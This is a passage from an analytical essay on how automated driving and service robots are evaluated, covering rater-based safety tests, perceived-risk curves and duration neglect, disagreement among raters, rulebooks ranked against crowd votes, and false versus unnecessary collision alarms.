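Driving quality is the largest group for every planner. It includes pointless lane changes, inefficient driving and abandoned merges. Some of these can be dangerous, but many are closer to the faults for which Waymo's raters deduct a single point. Poutine's failure rates in the separate groups add up to its overall rate, so few scenes probably had threats from more than one group. If so, about half of its failures were only quality faults. The share of scenes with a threat other than driving quality was about 32% for Poutine, 25% for VMA and between 22% and 25% for RAP.

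Those rates are still high for software that scores about as well as the recorded drives, but they indicate danger better than 65% and 51% do. Part of the conflict with RFS is therefore a matter of definition. A reference with one needless touch of the brakes might earn 9 from Waymo's raters, while a plan with the same fault could fail FluidTest completely.

The overall rate also hides differences between planners. RAP had the best overall rate and the fewest collision threats, but it failed on priority more often than the others. A developer choosing software for streets with many cyclists might prefer VMA, which came second overall.

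### Assuming that the recorded drive was right

As instructed, raters compare the two trajectories and don't judge whether the scene itself is perfect. Because they look only for added threats, a planner can match the recorded car but never be rated better than it. If the recorded car drives past a school too fast and the planner does the same, the planner passes because it has added no threat.

Treating the recorded drive as a good reference makes the question easier to answer, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues found that raters needed the recorded drive to give stable labels. The assumption is reasonable in most scenes, because the recorded car got through the event in real traffic. But some of the recordings show Waymo's software driving, and we can't tell from the recorded drives' average RFS of 8.13 whether some of them had faults.

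The choice of scenes also favours clear answers. Waymo released ratings for 479 validation scenes, and FluidTest used 151 of them. It excluded scenes with obvious uncertainty about what would happen next, scenes in which the recorded car kept a constant speed, and scenes with serious camera errors. The camera filter is necessary because raters can't judge a trajectory drawn in the wrong place. But the uncertainty filter removes many of the cases in which careful drivers might reasonably choose different actions. The kappa of 0.71 and the failure rates therefore apply to the clearer third of the scenes.

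### Failures that two planners share

Sun, Zheng and colleagues argue that, under a good measure, different planners should struggle in the same scenes. Under FluidTest, Poutine also failed in 73% of the scenes where RAP failed. When scenes were ranked by RFS, the overlap between each planner's worst 10% was only 25%. They conclude that FluidTest identifies hard scenes more reliably than RFS.

The comparison is misleading because FluidTest fails far more plans. If Poutine fails in 65% of scenes, about 65% of RAP's failures will also be Poutine failures by chance alone. The overlap expected by chance is only 10% for two sets that each contain 10% of the scenes. The table also shows the overlap as a share of all scenes in which either planner failed, which treats the two planners equally.

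| How failures were chosen | Share of RAP's failures | By chance | Share of either planner's failures | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any added threat | 73% | 65% | 47% | 40% |
| Worst 10% by RFS | 25% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Worst 10% by distance from the recorded drive | 56% | 10% | 39% | 5% |

FluidTest's overlap is only slightly above chance on either calculation. The overlap for RFS is more than twice the chance level, but it is based on only four shared scenes. Distance from the recorded drive does best by a wide margin, with nine shared scenes compared with fewer than two expected by chance.

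The baseline for FluidTest is somewhat uncertain. The overlap figures include 80 failures for Poutine and 63 for RAP, which match the rates of 65% and 51% only if the total was about 123 scenes. The researchers may have left out scenes where a rater was unsure. If the total was 151, chance would give 53% in the first comparison and 30% in the second, and FluidTest's overlap would be more impressive, though still much less so than the overlap for distance.

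Overlap is a doubtful test of a safety measure because a rater who failed every plan in every scene would produce an overlap of 100%. Two planners with different weaknesses should also fail in different scenes. RAP and Poutine differ most on collisions, so a measure that caught only collisions might show less overlap and be more useful to both developers.

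## What does one rating hide about how risk unfolds?

Waymo's raters give a single score to each five-second plan, which starts from one critical moment. A sense of danger can rise and fade within those five seconds, and the score doesn't show how long it lasted.

Suppose two people watch different six-second clips of automated driving on a motorway. Both feel most at risk for one second, at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first clip, a car cuts in on an otherwise quiet road, and the viewer's sense of risk is 1 for the other five seconds. In the second, the automated car follows a lorry too closely before the lorry brakes, and the viewer's sense of risk is 5 for the other five seconds. Their averages are 1.8 and 5.2, but both would answer 6 if a researcher asked them to rate the most dangerous moment.

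### Why duration drops out of memory

Even a rating of the whole episode may not reflect how long it lasted. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short films that changed little from start to finish, such as footage of penguins diving off a glacier or a surgeon amputating a limb. Each student saw some films in full and others cut to about a third of their length. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then rated each film as a whole.

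For the unpleasant films, students' overall ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with the worst moment and only 0.25 with duration. Longer versions got worse ratings, but apparently because students felt worse as the film went on. Once the researchers accounted for the worst and final moments, the correlation with duration was −0.02. They suggest that people judge an experience from a few remembered "snapshots" instead of adding up every moment. Each student's correlations came from only six films, so the figures are rough.

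A milder ending can make a bad experience seem better, even if it also makes the experience longer. In earlier work that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. Similarly, a passenger frightened by a car's driving might rate the ride better if the car then drives gently for a while.

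Later research supports the finding that people neglect duration when they rate an experience, but it doesn't show that the worst moment matters more than the average. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between overall ratings and the peak and end of an experience. The average of all the moments correlated with overall ratings about as strongly, while duration had essentially no effect. A question about the whole clip might therefore separate the two motorway viewers better than a question about the worst moment, but it would probably still not separate six seconds of tailgating from sixty.

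### Inferring a curve from clip ratings

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover how perceived risk changes between ratings. They scripted 105 motorway events, such as a car ahead braking hard or another vehicle merging in front, and cut each 30- or 36-second event into six-second clips. Online participants watched the clips in order and rated the most dangerous moment in each from 0 to 10. The final dataset contains 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people.

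The researchers also needed to know how a feeling of risk typically rises and falls, so they used an earlier simulator experiment from *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-five people supervised an automated car and pressed a sensor on the steering wheel harder when they felt less safe. Their responses tended to rise quickly and fade slowly.

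The researchers then built a curve for each participant and event:

1. They took the time of each manoeuvre, such as a lane change or the start of braking, from the script.
2. At each of these times they placed a response with the fast rise and slow fall seen in the simulator.
3. They added a background level of risk and combined any responses that overlapped.
4. They adjusted the heights until the highest point of the curve in each clip roughly matched the participant's rating.

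They calculated three measures from the curves. Total perceived risk is the area under the curve, and average perceived risk is that area divided by the length of the clip. The third measure, concentration, shows whether the risk came in a short burst. To calculate it, the researchers subtract the lowest value in the clip from the whole curve, which leaves a curve *x*, and then compute:

$$F = \frac{(\text{average of } x)^2}{\text{average of } x^2}$$

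*F* is close to 0 for a brief spike and is 1 for a flat curve. The table shows the measures for the two viewers from the start of the section.

| | Car cuts in | Following too closely |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 6 | 6 |
| Total (points × seconds) | 11 | 31 |
| Average | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Concentration (*F*) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The concentration is the same for both because each has a one-second spike above a steady level, and subtracting the lowest value removes that level. A developer therefore also needs the average or total.

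He et al. found a similar pair among their own clips. In one, the automated car follows another closely, and peak and average perceived risk are both 5.41. In the other, the car ahead brakes, and perceived risk peaks at 5.11 but averages only 2.78.

The researchers say such differences are consistent with people neglecting duration. But they had told participants to rate the most dangerous moment, so anyone who followed the instruction would have ignored duration. The study shows what a worst-moment question leaves out, but not whether people would ignore duration without that instruction.

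### How far to trust the curve

The researchers returned to the simulator data to test the method because it included continuous ratings for comparison. They took nine events that they had not used to set the response shape and cut 18 seconds of each into three clips. They gave the model only the highest rating in each clip and the first and last values of the recording. The curves it produced had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the continuous ratings and a typical error of 0.29 points on the 10-point scale.

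This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the main task. The online participants never gave a first and last value. All nine test events were of one type, in which a vehicle merges and then brakes hard, while the online study had four types. The response shape came from the same 25 people who supplied the test ratings, so the test doesn't show that the shape fits anyone else.

Much of the detail in the curve also comes from the method's assumptions. In the close-following clip, the peak equals the average because the curve is flat, and it is probably flat because the script has no manoeuvre there. A viewer who was alarmed at first and then got used to the short gap could have given the same rating. He et al. caution against using the curves to infer exactly when risk peaked within a clip.

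The researchers' screening may have made the curves look more uniform than people's reactions were. They dropped a participant's ratings for an event if those ratings had a correlation below 0.3 with the group's average pattern. Each person rated 84 clips, so 2,164 people should have produced 181,776 ratings, and about 22% are missing from the final data. Some of the missing ratings must have come from inattentive participants, but others may have come from people who felt uneasy at different times from the majority, which is a real difference in how risk unfolded for them.

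The participants also watched videos, so they couldn't brake or feel the car move, and they saw only scripted motorway scenes. The results may not carry over to a passenger in a real car, or to a city street with pedestrians.

### Different cues as risk rises and falls

He and colleagues next trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' motion. On events it hadn't seen in training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the curves. The researchers then estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions, and sorted the inputs into conflict cues and stability cues. Conflict cues include how fast the gap between the vehicles is shrinking and how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash. Stability cues include the vehicles' speeds and the distance between them.

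At medium risk, conflict cues made up 42.5% of the total contribution when risk was steady and 58.2% when it was rising. Stability cues mattered more when risk was falling than when it was rising. This makes sense because a shrinking 15-metre gap requires a reaction, while the same gap after the danger has passed mainly shows how much room is left. A rule-based score that keeps the weights on closing speed and distance fixed throughout an event would miss this change.

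As the researchers acknowledge, the percentages describe the network, not people's thoughts. The way they built the curves may also explain part of the pattern. They made risk rise just after scripted braking and lane changes, when closing speed and required braking also tend to change, so those inputs would probably be useful to a network at that point.

### Feeling at risk and being at risk

All these ratings measure perceived risk (how dangerous a situation feels), not the actual risk of harm. He et al. did not compare the two in the motorway study, so a rating of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of a crash.

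The two often rise and fall together when the danger is easy to see. In the simulator experiment, participants felt more at risk when the gap to the vehicle ahead was smaller and when that vehicle braked harder. A simple formula based mainly on the gap and the braking closely matched the average ratings of the 20 events, with a correlation of 0.98.

But people can also feel different levels of risk in the same situation. In that formula, a driver with 20 more years of experience rates the same event about 0.8 points lower. Some of this gap could reflect a real difference in risk, because an experienced driver may be better at taking over.

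Expectations can change perceived risk even when nothing on the road has changed. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people rode in a simulated automated car that stopped at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing. Partway through, the researchers falsely told them that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant then thought the car was driving more aggressively, and was surprised to learn that it was repeating an earlier run.

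The pedestrian also affected comfort, but only when the car drove more dynamically. The drop in comfort was then twice as large with a pedestrian as without one. The car's motion was the same apart from the length of the stop, so a score based on acceleration and braking would miss the effect. The larger drop isn't a misperception, because the car could now hit someone.

Perceived risk can also be too low, especially when the hazard is hidden. A passenger in a car passing a school queue at 17 mph might feel calm until a child runs out.

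Duration also affects actual risk more than people's memories suggest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each second of tailgating carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash and one second of hard braking carries a 20-in-a-million chance. Tailgating for more than 20 seconds is then riskier than the braking, and tailgating for ten minutes is 30 times as risky. A passenger asked for the worst moment would probably still name the braking.

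Developers have reason to measure both perceived and actual risk. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) warns that drivers who misjudge risk may distrust the automation and intervene unnecessarily. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) recommends assessing both kinds of risk together, partly because drivers can't see how an automated system makes its decisions.

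### Rating while the car is moving

Researchers can ask people to rate continuously instead of inferring a curve. Van Elburg and colleagues gave participants a knob that ran from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). The ratings showed discomfort during cornering and braking, then relief or even positive comfort as the ride went on, a recovery that one rating at the end would have hidden.

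Continuous ratings lag behind events because people have to notice a change, judge it and move their hand. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that people using a slider register large changes within seconds. That is fast enough for a long film, but with six-second clips a late response could fall in the next clip. Pupil size may react sooner. In He and colleagues' nine test events, it changed a median of 0.4 seconds before the inferred risk curve, but the timing varied widely and the match was statistically significant in only four events.

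Rating also takes effort. In the 2022 simulator study, He and colleagues report that pressing the sensor added to drivers' workload and that drivers sometimes forgot to do it. They add that a similar method worked less well on real roads, where drivers missed many events. In the data, a driver who forgets to press a sensor appears to feel no risk, while one who forgets to turn a knob appears to feel the same risk as before.

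Rating an experience could also change it, as van Elburg and colleagues point out. Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment is mildly reassuring. A new group watched the same films without a slider, knowing they would rank them afterwards. Their average rankings of the unpleasant films correlated at 0.86 with the first group's overall ratings. But these viewers only had to watch, while someone supervising an automated car must also be ready to brake.

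Little research examines which device works best. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) describes the literature on using such devices in automated vehicles as limited and mostly about trust and comfort. Van Elburg and colleagues cite one simulator study in which occasional smartphone ratings were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing.

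In the 2022 study, participants also rated each event aloud afterwards, and their average answers correlated at 0.98 with the average peaks of their continuous ratings. So a question after each event may be enough if a developer only needs to know which events felt most dangerous. The developer needs continuous ratings from at least some people, in scenes like the ones under test, to find out how long the feeling lasted.

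## When raters disagree, is one of them wrong?

Raters who watch the same clip and answer the same question often disagree. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) had 34 people compare two simulated drives through the same traffic. The car hit another vehicle in the first drive and a pedestrian in the second. Twenty-nine people judged the first more reasonable, but five preferred the second.

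The animations in this study didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened. Some of those five may have had the same values as everybody else but not realised that the car hit a person.

### Four causes of disagreement

A rater can make a mistake, such as reading the scale backwards or looking away at the wrong moment. Raters can lack information, as they may have with the pedestrian clip. Several actions can be reasonable in the same scene, such as passing a stopped van or waiting behind it. Or two people can see the same facts but differ in values or tolerance for risk. One may accept a robot passing half a metre from a patient on crutches because it speeds up deliveries, while the other may not.

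These causes are close to the categories that *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) uses for disagreements about offensive language. Differences in personal view were the most common cause among those disagreements, according to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026). That ranking may not hold for driving, where how well a rater can see the scene and what they know about the car's speed matter much more.

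Different evidence points to each cause:

| Cause | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Slip | The rater answers differently on a repeat, or corrects the answer on review |
| Missing information | Answers converge once everyone knows the speed, the robot's task or what was behind the parked car |
| Several reasonable answers | Raters who chose different actions also accept each other's choice |
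| Different values or tolerance for risk | Raters agree on the facts, repeat their answers, and lean the same way across many scenes |

The easiest of these checks is to ask the same question again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with each other. If a rater gives the same clip a 2 on Monday and a 5 on Friday, a 3-point difference from another rater is weak evidence that the two really disagree. But people can also change their answers because a case is hard, and a rater who missed a collision in the clip will probably miss it again and give the same score. A repeated answer therefore makes a slip less likely, but it doesn't show that the rater has different values.

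Raters can also review their disagreements afterwards. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that were different but equally correct, agreement was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining disagreements, annotators had read the comment differently but still recognised the different readings as valid. The same review would be easy to run on driving clips, though some raters might agree with a colleague just to be polite.

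Unclear instructions can produce a disagreement that looks like any of the four. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates unclear instructions from data that lacks the answer, because the remedies differ. Rewriting the question helps if some raters took "safe" to mean that nobody was hurt and others took it to mean that the risk was low, but it can't help if the camera never showed the cyclist.

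Disagreement can also depend on timing. In *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked 74 licensed drivers to watch encounters with pedestrians and mark, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car. Between 9 and 24 people labelled each of the 196 videos. In over 58% of scenes, the share of raters who disagreed with the most common answer averaged less than 20%. But in over 30% of cases, there was a moment when no answer had the support of half the raters.

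Some of those moments probably came from raters who reached the same conclusion at different times. If one driver decides at second 4 that the pedestrian will cross, and another decides this at second 5, they disagree completely for one second and agree for the rest of the clip. The researchers found that people placed these changes of judgment at different moments. They also collected a written reason for each change, which makes it possible to check whether two raters noticed different things.

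### One average, two decisions

Suppose six people rate a hospital robot's pass from 1 to 5. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 have the same average but call for different decisions.

In the first case, everybody finds the pass mediocre. The hospital could ask the developer to make the robot a little slower or smoother, but nothing suggests that this is urgent. In the second, half the raters find the pass unacceptable, and the hospital should find out why before the robot makes another one. If the three raters who gave low scores misread the scale, the hospital can ask them again. If they didn't know that the robot was carrying a defibrillator, a siren or a sign might be enough. If they are patients on crutches and the other three are nurses, the robot needs to give patients more room, even if the nurses like the way it passes.

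A rule that passes any robot with an average rating of at least 3 treats the two cases alike. Failing any robot that more than one rater in ten gives a 1 would separate them, but six ratings are far too few to apply that rule. If three of six randomly chosen people give a 1, the share of the wider population who would do so could plausibly be between 12% and 88%.

### How often one driver agrees with the crowd

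Researchers had learned from people's preferences before, but when Helou and colleagues built their dataset, no public dataset recorded preferences between different ways of driving through the same traffic. They simulated 576 drives through 92 scenarios and paired the drives. On Amazon's crowd-work site, 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable drive in each. They made 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

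To turn these choices into one answer per pair, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each drive a positive score *s* so that the scores fit the votes as well as possible:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The drive with the higher score counts as the more reasonable one. The median rater agreed with the group's answer on 84.1% of pairs.

The 84% figure measures how often one person agrees with the group, and two people probably agree with each other less often. If each matches the group on 84% of pairs, and their departures from it are unrelated, they agree with each other on about 73% (0.84² + 0.16²), compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. The true figure is probably somewhat above 73%, because people tend to depart from the group on the same hard pairs.

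The scenarios were also harder than ordinary driving. Helou and colleagues chose them to force trade-offs, and the car broke at least one of their 14 driving rules in about 96% of the drives. But the scenarios were simple in other ways, with sunny weather, no traffic lights and no cyclists. The 84% comes from these clips, so it doesn't show how much drivers agree in general.

About 11% of the pairs split the raters 60–40 or closer. Because the raters had to pick one drive, an even split could mean that they formed two firm camps or that they all found the drives equally good and chose almost at random. The 1s and 5s raised the same problem, but a forced choice makes it worse because even the full list of votes can't separate the two cases. Helou and colleagues recommend that future raters comment on each choice, which would help to tell the cases apart.

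### Ranking the rules

Helou and colleagues used the votes to test a rulebook, a method of judging driving. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. A collision rule, for example, might measure the energy transferred to human bodies, so a slow impact counts as less bad than a fast one. The rules have an order of priority, but some pairs can be unranked.

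One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. In a fully ranked rulebook, this means finding the first rule on which the trajectories differ and choosing the trajectory that breaks it less. A weighted average like EPDMS lets enough progress make up for leaving the lane, but in a rulebook no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a collision if the collision rule ranks above them.

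Censi and colleagues give an example similar to the stopped van. A car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane line to leave more room. In their rulebook, getting past has the highest priority, while keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle are unranked against each other. Stopping therefore ranks below both ways of passing, but neither way of passing ranks above the other, so both are acceptable. A developer or regulator who wants a single answer can add a ranking between the two unranked rules.

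The rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested came from experts who hadn't seen the votes. It matched the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare, but there were 118 it couldn't. With a small decision tree to settle those, it matched the crowd on 78.4% of all pairs. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% after training on the votes. The table divides the pairs by how much the raters agreed.

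| Raters on the majority side | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57% | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72% | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75% | 83% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 87% | 93% |

Errors in the top row matter little, because people were split almost evenly on those pairs. Errors in the bottom row, which make up about a quarter of all the rulebook's errors, are much harder to excuse, because more than nine in ten people agreed on an answer that differed from the rulebook's.

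Strict ranking explains one of these errors. All 14 raters preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road over one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook gave the opposite result because it ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, and under strict ranking even a tiny violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below a threshold learned from data.

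### Does each scene need its own ranking?

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a larger rulebook of 19 rules and tested it on the same votes. They sorted the rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules, rules about staying on the road, and rules about being predictable to others. A developer can then rank a few groups instead of every pair of rules. For an ambulance on duty, for example, the developer might move making progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

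This rulebook matched the crowd on 80.9% of pairs when it used one ranking for all scenarios. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to variation between people, since the median rater matched the crowd only 84% of the time. That is partly right, but a model could match the crowd on every pair, even though no individual does, because the crowd's answer to each pair is fixed.

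The researchers then looked for the best ranking in each scenario separately, keeping the safety-critical rules at the top and reordering the other four groups. The match rose to 86.0%. They conclude that people's preferences depend on context.

The conclusion is plausible, but this number is weak evidence for it. The search picked each scenario's ranking using the same votes that were then used to score it, and Chang and colleagues describe no held-out test for this step. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and the search could keep the original order whenever no other scored higher. Some improvement was therefore almost certain, even if context made no difference.

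The gain is also small enough that luck could explain much of it. Five percentage points of 1,682 pairs is 84 pairs, or 0.9 per scenario. If a new ranking changes four answers in a scenario, and each change is as likely to be wrong as right, it gets exactly three right a quarter of the time, for a net gain of two pairs, and all four right one time in 16, for a net gain of four. A search that keeps the new ranking only when it helps would then gain 0.75 pairs per scenario on average (2/4 + 4/16), even though the new ranking is no better than the original on average. Luck would add less if the original ranking was usually right on those pairs, and more if the search could choose among several alternatives, as this one could.

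When Chang and colleagues tuned the rules' thresholds, such as how much clearance counts as enough, they did test on scenarios kept out of the tuning. The match rose by only 0.9 points, to 81.8%. A fair test of the rankings would work similarly, for example by tuning a scenario's ranking on some of its drives and testing it on others. It would have to hold out whole drives, not just pairs, because a scenario has only about six drives and each appears in several pairs.

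One of their examples is better evidence that context matters than the overall score is. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the default ranking favours swerving away to restore the clearance. Most raters preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the closeness. That reason should apply elsewhere, so a developer could write a rule that closeness counts for less when the other person causes it, then check whether the rulebook matches raters' preferences better in new scenes.

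Even when a rulebook's preferences match people's, that doesn't show they have the same basis. When Chang and colleagues changed how they determined which vehicles were in front of the car or beside it, the rulebook's preference changed in only 23 pairs, but the deciding rule changed in 251.

### Predicting one person's answer

Averaging and rulebooks both produce one answer for everybody. *StARS* records who gave each rating and predicts what that person would think of a robot's action, much as a streaming service predicts which films a subscriber will like. The model learns one list of numbers for each person and another for each scene. Multiplying the two lists shows how well the scene suits that person's preferences. The model also learns an offset for each person, which captures whether they generally rate high or low.

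The researchers compared each version of StARS with a model that saw only the scene and so had to predict the same rating for everyone. On MannersDB+, the collection of household scenes with 444 raters, the best scene-only model's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with individual ratings. Taking the rater into account raised the correlation to 0.57. The share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from about a tenth to about a third. The typical error fell from 1.26 points to 1.09.

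The gain was smaller on SocNav1, a robot navigation dataset, where the correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.94. The scene alone already predicted those ratings well, and only 12 people gave them.

The MannersDB+ result shows that much of the disagreement wasn't random error, because random errors can't be predicted from the same person's other ratings. But it doesn't show how much came from different preferences. Part of the gain must come from the offsets, and a person who rates everything a point lower may be more cautious or may just use the scale differently. An offset also hardly affects which action the robot should choose, since it lowers the scores of vacuuming and serving drinks alike. A version of StARS with only offsets would show how much of the gain is left for differences in preference to explain, but the researchers don't report one.

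They also tested StARS on new ratings from people whose earlier ratings it already had, and the model improved fastest with the first new ratings. A household robot could learn its owner's preferences this way. But a delivery robot on a pavement meets strangers who have given no ratings, often several at once, so it needs one way of passing that suits nearly all of them.

### Does it matter who is rating?

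There is little evidence that experience, culture or vulnerability changes how people rate the physical safety of a particular action. A robot that has no information about a stranger's preferences may therefore be unable to rely on group patterns instead, such as whether older people want more room.

Much of the evidence on group differences concerns general attitudes. *Perceptions of Safety Without Experience* (Best, 2025) found that older people in a US panel of 2,203 tended to see automated vehicles as less safe. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) found that Japanese participants reported more fear and threat from public robots than German participants, but also more enjoyment, and that the two groups did not differ in discomfort. Neither result shows whether the groups would differ in how they judge the same robot or vehicle passing half a metre away. Earlier work cited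 by Tan and colleagues found cultural differences in the distance people keep from humanoid robots, which is more relevant but concerns behaviour rather than judgement.

In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of three streets in Seoul to show day or midnight and to include a delivery robot, a humanoid or no robot. Twenty-five volunteers chose the safer-looking image in each pair. They picked the humanoid over the empty street in 19% of daytime comparisons and 37% of night-time ones. Some said they felt safer with a robot on a dark street, while others worried that it might malfunction. Women picked the humanoid over the empty street slightly less often than men (24% against 32%), but with only 12 women and 13 men, this difference could easily be due to chance. The images were still, so the volunteers couldn't judge how a robot moved.

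The researchers also gave the task to two language models playing 500 fictional Koreans. The models' older characters were less likely to choose the delivery robot over an empty street, but this is a finding about the models. With one model, Gemma, female characters chose the humanoid more often than male characters did, the reverse of the difference among the human volunteers. Because simulated answers can reverse a difference found in real people, they can't fill the gap in the human evidence.

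When novice and experienced drivers rate risk differently, either group could be wrong, or the risk itself could differ between them. He and colleagues found that more experienced drivers felt less at risk in the same motorway events, which might suggest that novices exaggerate danger. But *Perceived invulnerability in traffic* describes inexperienced drivers as more likely to misjudge traffic and overestimate their control, which would make them underrate danger.

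Larger studies exist for other kinds of safety. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) had 630 people rate how harmful they found AI-generated images, from 0 to 4. Women gave an average of 1.08 and men 0.85. The probability that a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. So even when groups clearly differ, knowing a person's group does little to predict their rating. These figures shouldn't be applied to robots on the street, because being offended by an image is very different from being passed by a robot.

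None of these studies compared how disabled and non-disabled people rate the same manoeuvre. This is the most serious gap, because the same pass is more dangerous for a person who can't step aside quickly. A lower rating from that person may accurately reflect a higher risk rather than greater caution.

### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Some researchers argue that datasets should preserve disagreement because it is informative. *Consistency is Key* warns that combining labels can erase minority perspectives. If one pedestrian in ten is unsteady on their feet, a majority vote will exclude that group's view every time. Relying on a few experts can have a similar effect. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, trained safety raters labeled as safe many images that the wider group found harmful, particularly those involving bias.

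One argument for settling on a single answer is that somebody has to act. A car can't both pass the van and wait behind it, and a regulator has to approve a vehicle or refuse it. Manufacturers need to know the standard before they build the car. Some answers also don't belong in that standard. Two of the models that Helou and colleagues trained on the crowd's votes, including the random forest, ranked the drive in which the car hit the pedestrian above the other drive, which 29 of 34 people had chosen. The rulebook ranked the two drives correctly because it gives top priority to avoiding collisions with people.

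Developers also have a technical reason to want clean labels. Sun and colleagues, who built DriveJudge, argue that forcing raters to choose between two equally reasonable trajectories adds noise to the test. This is a good reason not to force a choice, but it doesn't justify their decision to delete those pairs, because labeling them "both acceptable" would also remove the noise.

Keeping raters' disagreement in the data can improve a model's predictions, but the size of the benefit varies. Jing and colleagues trained models to predict pedestrians' intentions and gave less weight to moments on which the raters disagreed. One simple model's accuracy, averaged over the two answers "cross" and "not cross", rose from 53.9% to 59.7%. Their own more elaborate model gained only 0.1 percentage points. This method uses disagreement only as a sign that a label is unreliable, so it doesn't preserve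 the minority's view.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about what to record and the other about what to decide. A regulator can keep every rating and still set one rule. Censi and colleagues propose something similar for rulebooks, where national regulations would ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules after public discussion, and developers would settle whatever the regulations left open. Cars could learn details from local driving, such as the usual clearance, as long as the safety rules took priority.

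People still disagree about how many objections, and whose, should be enough to fail a system. Going by the number of objectors is a poor approach when the people who object are the ones who would be hurt. If patients rate the robot's pass 1 and nurses rate it 5, a hospital could require a metre of clearance on the wards and half a metre in the staff corridors. Each area would then have a single enforceable limit, which the hospital could not have worked out from the average rating of 3.

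## Who can judge the help given to a driver or a blind pedestrian?

A patient can judge how a hospital robot passes by watching it. A warning or a spoken direction is harder to judge, because its value depends on what the person receiving it already knows. An alarm about a braking car can prevent a crash if the driver is looking at the radio, but it adds nothing if the driver's foot is already on the brake. Someone watching only a video of the road ahead couldn't tell whether the driver needed the alarm.

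### Two kinds of wrong alarm

Suppose a collision warning sounds twice during a journey. The first time, the sensor has reacted to noise on an empty road, so the warning is a false alarm. The second time, the car ahead is slowing gently to turn right, and the driver has already seen it. This is an unnecessary alarm, because the system detected a real vehicle, as its designers intended, but the driver didn't need the warning.

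A developer who labels each alarm correct or incorrect would probably mark both the false alarm and the unnecessary one incorrect, and couldn't tell from the labels what to fix. A better sensor might prevent the false alarm, but it would still detect the turning car, so the unnecessary alarm would still sound. To prevent that one, the system has to use more context, such as how hard the car ahead is braking or where the driver is looking.

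Soto, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing unnecessary alerts in pedestrian protection systems based on P2V communications*, draw the same distinction for systems in which pedestrians' phones send their positions to nearby cars. They describe an earlier design that alerts the driver to a pedestrian on the opposite pavement. The pedestrian is never in danger, but the alert isn't a false positive because the designers included both pavements in the alert zone.

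Soto and colleagues' simplest algorithm alerts the driver to anyone within a set distance. The strictest does so only if the pedestrian is ahead of the car and close to a crossing that is also ahead of the car and near it. This should remove many unnecessary alerts, but it would not warn the driver about a child about to run out between parked cars far from a crossing. Soto and colleagues suggest treating anyone who steps off the pavement as close to a crossing, though they say smartphones can't yet locate people precisely enough for this.

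Under one definition, an alert is unnecessary if the situation doesn't lead to real danger. This definition relies on hindsight, so an alert about children outside a school would count as unnecessary whenever none of them ran into the road. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) instead defines the term by whether the driver saw a hazard at the time.

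### What drivers did after each kind

Lees and Lee tested the two kinds of alarm on 64 people aged 20 to 35 in a driving simulator. Each person drove through a town at 35 mph for about 27 minutes and encountered 17 events. Twelve of these, such as a lorry drifting briefly into the driver's lane, needed no response. In the other five, the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a crash.

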